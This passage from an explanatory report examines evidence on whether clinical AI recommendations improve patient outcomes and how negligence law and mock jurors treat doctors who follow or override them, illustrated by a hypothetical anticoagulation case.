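Most trials of prescribing alerts measure only what the doctor prescribed. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found better prescribing. Only 11 reported what happened to patients. Seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care, and two found no significant effect. The other two were the Philadelphia trial and a study that found more infections after surgery. Most of the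 69 studies fell short of the review's quality standards.

The most encouraging recent result comes from a trial of 21,603 stroke patients at 77 Chinese hospitals (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026, *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*). Researchers randomly assigned 38 of the hospitals a system that analyses brain scans and recommends treatment. Over 12 months, patients at those hospitals had 27% fewer new strokes, heart attacks and related deaths than patients at the other hospitals, according to BMJ Group's *AI-guided stroke system cut new vascular events by 27%* (2026).

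This trial is much stronger evidence than a high score on simulated cases, and it shows that advice can improve outcomes when serious events are common enough for a difference to be measured. Stroke patients often have another stroke, whereas most of Penda's patients recover whatever the clinical officer does. But because the trial compared hospitals with and without the system, it doesn't show that a doctor who rejected a particular recommendation made the wrong choice.

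*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. Doctors were shown warnings of sudden kidney damage for a randomly chosen group of these patients. The warnings made no difference overall, but at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 8.6% in the group without. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, and it may be partly chance because these hospitals had only about an eighth of the patients. Still, even a correct warning can lead to worse care if doctors respond to it badly.

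### Why harm from overriding is harder to see

Suppose Dr Parker gives the full dose and her patient bleeds. The bleed follows a drug that somebody ordered, so staff will probably suspect the drug and may report it. If she monitors instead and the patient dies of a larger clot, the death looks like the result of the disease, and staff may never look up what PE-TER recommended.

Hospitals also seldom follow up overrides. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that in acute care an override is usually a single event, recorded with little context and no later outcome. They think the treatment of long-term illnesses would provide better data, because the same clinician sees the same patients for months. They work for a company that develops AI systems that recommend treatment, and have not yet reported results.

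Even when hospitals keep good records, comparing patients whose clinicians followed the advice with those whose clinicians overrode it can be misleading. Clinicians may override more often when a patient is very ill or unusual. In this made-up example, overriding makes no difference to anyone's chance of dying:

| | Clinician followed the advice | Clinician overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable patients | 36 of 720 died (5%) | 4 of 80 died (5%) |
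| Very ill patients | 30 of 100 died (30%) | 30 of 100 died (30%) |
| **All patients** | 66 of 820 died (8%) | 34 of 180 died (19%) |

A hospital that looked only at the last row would conclude that overriding more than doubled the death rate.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five American hospitals that used an early warning system called TREWS. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest. Prompt attention to the alert may well have saved lives. But clinicians may also have been slower to confirm alerts for patients with confusing symptoms, who were harder to treat anyway, and the adjustment can't account for differences missing from the records.

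Patients' own reports are also an unreliable guide to whether their treatment was appropriate. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they wanted. An officer who ignores an alert and prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic may therefore have a more satisfied patient.

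A system that learns from clinicians' overrides without knowing what happened to the patients can get worse. Singh and colleagues imagine that 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject a recommended heart failure drug because they have never started a patient on it. If the software treats every rejection as a sign of bad advice, it will stop recommending a drug that would have kept some patients out of hospital. The clinicians in this example needed training or a colleague's help. The patients who went without the drug would be hard to identify.

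A randomised trial could measure more directly how overriding advice affects patients. Clinicians would write down a plan before seeing any advice. Whenever the system disagreed with the plan, the software would randomly show or hide its recommendation, and researchers would follow both groups of patients. This would be ethical only where clinicians were unsure whether they or the system were usually right, and the software should never hide an urgent safety warning. The trial would need fewer patients than one that also counted cases where the clinician and the system already agreed, because it would focus on patients for whom the advice could make a difference.

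## How liability law treats following and overriding

If Dr Parker's patient has a serious bleed or dies of a larger clot, the family may sue, and PE-TER's recommendation could become evidence. To win a negligence claim, the family would generally have to prove that Dr Parker owed the patient a duty of care, that her treatment fell below the standard of care, that the patient suffered harm, and that the poor treatment caused it. Nobody is likely to dispute the duty, because doctors owe one to the patients they treat.

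The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances, so a clinician can make the wrong choice without being negligent. A patient who sues over software advice must show that the doctor's decision to follow or depart from it was "unreasonable", according to Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024).

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains how English courts apply the standard of care. Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must be logically defensible. American courts traditionally compared a doctor's conduct with customary practice, and some now ask what a reasonable physician would do. In the United States, a jury usually decides after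 hearing experts hired by each side. English judges decide such cases without a jury, and German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

Guidelines on small clots allow either monitoring or anticoagulation, so Dr Parker could probably defend either plan. Careless monitoring would be harder to defend, for example if she never ordered an ultrasound of the patient's legs.

A claim can also fail on causation. Suppose Dr Parker monitors, the patient has another clot, and the family argues that heparin would have prevented it. They have to show that this is more likely than not. If 60 of every 1,000 untreated patients and 20 of every 1,000 treated patients have another clot, the drug prevents 40 of the 60, and the family has a good argument. If 35 treated patients have another clot, the drug prevents only 25 of the 60, and the statistics support Dr Parker's defence. In general, the risk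 without the drug has to be more than double the risk with it. Berz describes an English case about contraceptive pills in which the court considered this "doubling of the risk" test, but notes that judges are reluctant to let statistics replace evidence about the individual.

### Standard and non-standard advice

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, considered eight scenarios in which an AI system's advice is standard or non-standard, right or wrong, and followed or rejected. In their main example, a system recommends a drug dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, and the non-standard dose is five times the standard one. They concluded that under American law a doctor risks liability only if the treatment was non-standard and the patient was harmed.

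In *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, Dai and Singh compare this position with a possible future in which the AI's advice becomes the standard of care. The patient is harmed in all four rows below.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Liable under current law? | Liable if AI sets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Follows it | No | No |
| Standard | Gives non-standard care | Yes | Yes |
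| Non-standard | Follows it | Yes | No |
| Non-standard | Gives standard care | No | Yes |

In the current-law column, liability depends on the treatment and not on the AI's advice, so a doctor gains no legal protection by following an unusual recommendation. Price and colleagues therefore thought the legally safest way to use AI was "as a confirmatory tool", according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Doctors who used AI only this way would lose most of the benefit of a system whose recommendations were better than their own judgement.

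Price and colleagues expected the law to change gradually. HealthExec quotes their prediction that doctors would be able to use AI advice to defend non-standard care "well before physicians are held liable for rejecting AI recommendations". Dai and Singh note that lawyers can already use a recommendation as evidence for either side, so the answers in the table are less absolute than they look.

The table also assumes that only one treatment is standard. Dr Parker is choosing between two acceptable plans, her own and PE-TER's, so on this analysis neither should expose her to liability, though jurors might see it differently.

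### How mock jurors judged treatment decisions

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the ovarian cancer example in an experiment. In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and randomly assigned each to one of four scenarios. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every scenario, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Higher ratings implied less liability.

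Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because courts in Germany rely on medical experts. The average ratings were:

| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
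|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The published paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. For non-standard advice, the 2020 participants slightly preferred doctors who accepted it, although Price and colleagues' analysis implies that rejecting it is safer. In the later samples, ratings of doctors who accepted non-standard advice did not differ significantly from ratings of those who rejected it.

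The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points among Americans in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two samples may also have differed in other ways. In 2020 Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, though their results held when they included everyone.

Participants rated reasonableness without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, so their ratings may differ from the verdicts a real jury would reach. Whenever the doctor in a scenario rejected the advice, the advice had been right, so the ratings can't show whether jurors object to rejecting advice in general. Jurors in real trials also mostly hear about overrides that went wrong, because nobody sues when a doctor rejects bad advice and the patient recovers.

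### Radiologists who contradict an AI finding

Hindsight may be even more damaging when a scan clearly shows what the doctor missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the scenario didn't mention AI, and 50% did when the AI had missed the bleed too. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports that 72.9% did when the AI had found it. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour.

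When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when participants also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A doctor's lawyer would therefore want evidence of the system's error rate, and a hospital that had never measured it might have none.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which the order of work also mattered. The radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when he or she looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the result. This gives doctors a legal reason to record their own view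 first, though a second look takes time. AJMC (2026) adds that it is unknown whether two readings would help if the AI had also missed the problem.

These results may exaggerate Dr Parker's risk, because a bleed is either present on a scan or not, whereas her expert witness could explain that many good doctors would have monitored a small clot. But a jury would still hear that the AI had recommended the drug that might have saved the patient.

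### What courts have decided

As of December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether a clinician was negligent for following or overriding an AI treatment recommendation. Such a ruling could be hard to find, since most malpractice cases settle privately and the rest can take years. Stanford HAI's researchers reviewed 803 court cases and found only 51 relevant decisions about physical injuries involving software, some of them unrelated to health care. In his abstract for a Columbia University (2026) event on disagreements between clinicians and AI, Nicholson Price wrote that in many ways the legal answers "aren't fully known yet".

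The closest American case, *Skounakis v. Sotillo*, involved a weight-loss program. A woman died of a blocked coronary artery after her doctor prescribed an unusual combination of drugs. Her husband sued both the doctor and the company whose software had allegedly endorsed the combination (Weiss, 2018). The trial court excluded his expert witness and ruled against him, but an appeal court revived the case in March 2018. The appeal court's opinion has limited use as a precedent (New Jersey Courts, 2018). The appeal concerned the expert's evidence, so it didn't settle whether a doctor may rely on such software.

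*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2023 Alabama case in which the developer of software that screened patients for heart problems wasn't liable for a patient's death, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A contract like that can leave the doctor as the main person to sue. Patients also struggle to sue developers because American courts have hesitated to apply product liability law to software and FDA clearance can block some claims, according to Stanford HAI.

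More cases may be coming in England. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

### Whether a better record creates a duty to follow

Berz asks whether an English doctor could be negligent for rejecting advice from a system that outperforms the average doctor. Berz argues that doctors have no general duty under current law to follow AI recommendations, and that a system's better record alone shouldn't create one.

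A duty could arise if regulators had approved the system, it suited the patient, and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, had endorsed it. Doctors would also need to know the system's purpose and limits in advance, and to understand in clinical terms why it had made a particular recommendation. A doctor who then rejected the advice would have to explain why. The doctor could point to differences between the patient and those the system was designed for, or to evidence that it was biased, but "mere unease" would not be enough.

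Once most doctors relied on an AI system, courts could treat its use as ordinary competent practice even without a formal endorsement. Tobia and colleagues expect something similar in the United States, because participants in their study judged what was reasonable in line with what they thought most doctors would do.

Berz thinks a good average record isn't enough, because a system can outperform the average doctor and still do worse than the doctor using it, in a particular hospital or for a particular kind of patient.

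Opacity adds another difficulty, because it makes the risk hard to estimate. American lawyers sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose that phoning a specialist before overriding PE-TER costs $50 and could prevent an injury worth $500,000. If the call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the injury, it is worth $500 and Dr Parker should make it. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the call is worth only $5. If all she knows is that the chance lies somewhere between the two, the formula can't tell her whether to call. English courts weigh similar considerations without treating them as a formula.

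Berz's argument has two weak points. It depends on whether the AI was better than the particular doctor, but negligence law normally holds doctors to a common standard so that courts don't have to assess each one's ability. It also relies on tools such as heatmaps to make advice understandable, but in the experiments with biased models, heatmaps did little to help clinicians reject bad predictions. Evidence of how often the system had been right in similar disagreements might be a better basis for a duty.

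Following an endorsed system would usually count as reasonable, but it wouldn't excuse a doctor who ignored signs that the system was wrong. Berz imagines an AI system that fails to flag a brain tumour. A doctor who relied on it might be liable if other findings pointed to a tumour, or if the system had never been tested on patients like this one. Where a mistake could be very serious, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further simply because the system gives no visible reason for its output.

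Berz's analysis concerns machine-learning systems, mainly for diagnosis, and excludes chatbots. It is also an academic argument that no court has yet adopted.

### The recommendation as evidence

A saved recommendation can help either side in a lawsuit. If Dr Parker gave the full dose and the patient bled, she could use the record to show that a well-tested system had supported her decision. If she monitored and the patient died, the family could use it to show that she had known of another option, and when she learned of it. Without a record, the family might never learn that PE-TER had disagreed with her.

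Her own notes matter as much. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the advice, and that they give a reason beyond the system's recommendation. A note reading only "Disagree with PE-TER" would be nearly useless in court. A better note would record that the patient had bled before, was stable, had no clots in her legs on ultrasound, and preferred monitoring after hearing the risks of both plans.

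The part about the patient's preference also protects Dr Parker against a different claim. English doctors have to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives, and can be negligent for leaving out something that would have changed the patient's choice. Berz thinks doctors may therefore have to disclose that a system is known to perform worse for patients like this one.

A hospital's missing records can count against it in court. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to carry out required noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court wouldn't draw the inference the patient wanted from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz argues that courts could apply the same principles to hospitals that fail to save an AI system's output. The patient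 would still normally have to prove the case.

European Union law may make such duties clearer. When the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, hospitals will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but patients may not sue until years later. The EU has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants facing opaque systems. Berz thinks EU courts might still let patients rely more on circumstantial evidence when a hospital or developer has broken its record-keeping duties. The AI Act doesn't apply in the UK, where courts would look mainly to medical record-keeping duties, data protection law and earlier cases.

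### How fear of liability affects treatment

Doctors who expect jurors to blame them for contradicting AI have a reason to follow its recommendations. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, told Penn State that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients may then have scans, biopsies or drugs that their doctor thinks are unnecessary.

The legally safest choice isn't always the one jurors judge most leniently, because a patient who isn't harmed has little to sue over. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's risk also depends on how likely harm is:

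risk of liability = (chance of harm) × (chance of liability if harm occurs)

Suppose a doctor would be found liable in 20% of cases where following the advice led to harm, and in 40% of cases where overriding it did.

| Choice | Chance of harm | Risk of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 10% | 2.0% |
| Override, slightly safer for the patient | 8% | 3.2% |
| Override, much safer for the patient | 4% | 1.6% |

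In the second row, the treatment that is better for the patient exposes the doctor to more legal risk. With these figures, overriding reduces the doctor's legal risk only if it more than halves the patient's risk of harm. Fear of liability is therefore most likely to distort close decisions like Dr Parker's, and least likely to stop a doctor from rejecting obviously dangerous advice.

In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both treatment experiments, advises doctors to accept an AI's standard recommendations unless they have a strong intuition that the recommendation is wrong. When the recommendation is non-standard, he says they should use their best judgement, but accept it if in doubt. This guidance fits the 2020 results on legal liability, though the later experiment gives little support for accepting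 non-standard recommendations. It would also be a poor medical reason to give a patient five times the usual dose.

Some doctors might prefer not to ask the AI at all. Dai and Singh built a mathematical model of a doctor who is paid for using AI but may face more liability for ignoring it. In the model, the doctor uses AI in easy cases, where it adds little, and avoids it in some uncertain ones, where it could help. A more accurate system can make the doctor less willing to consult it for some patients, because overriding it would carry more liability. These are theoretical predictions, not observations of real doctors, and they wouldn't apply where a system gives advice automatically.

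In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when AI products used as intended injure patients. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants hospitals to be responsible for harmful errors if they required doctors to use the product. That would be fairer to a doctor who had no way to check the system's data. But it might not protect a doctor who overrides good advice, since the AI product wouldn't have caused the injury. A law that protected only doctors who followed AI would give doctors even more reason to follow it against their own judgement.

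Berz suggests that no-fault compensation might work better in some areas where opacity makes blame hard to assign. Injured patients could then receive money without proving negligence, whether the doctor followed or overrode the AI.
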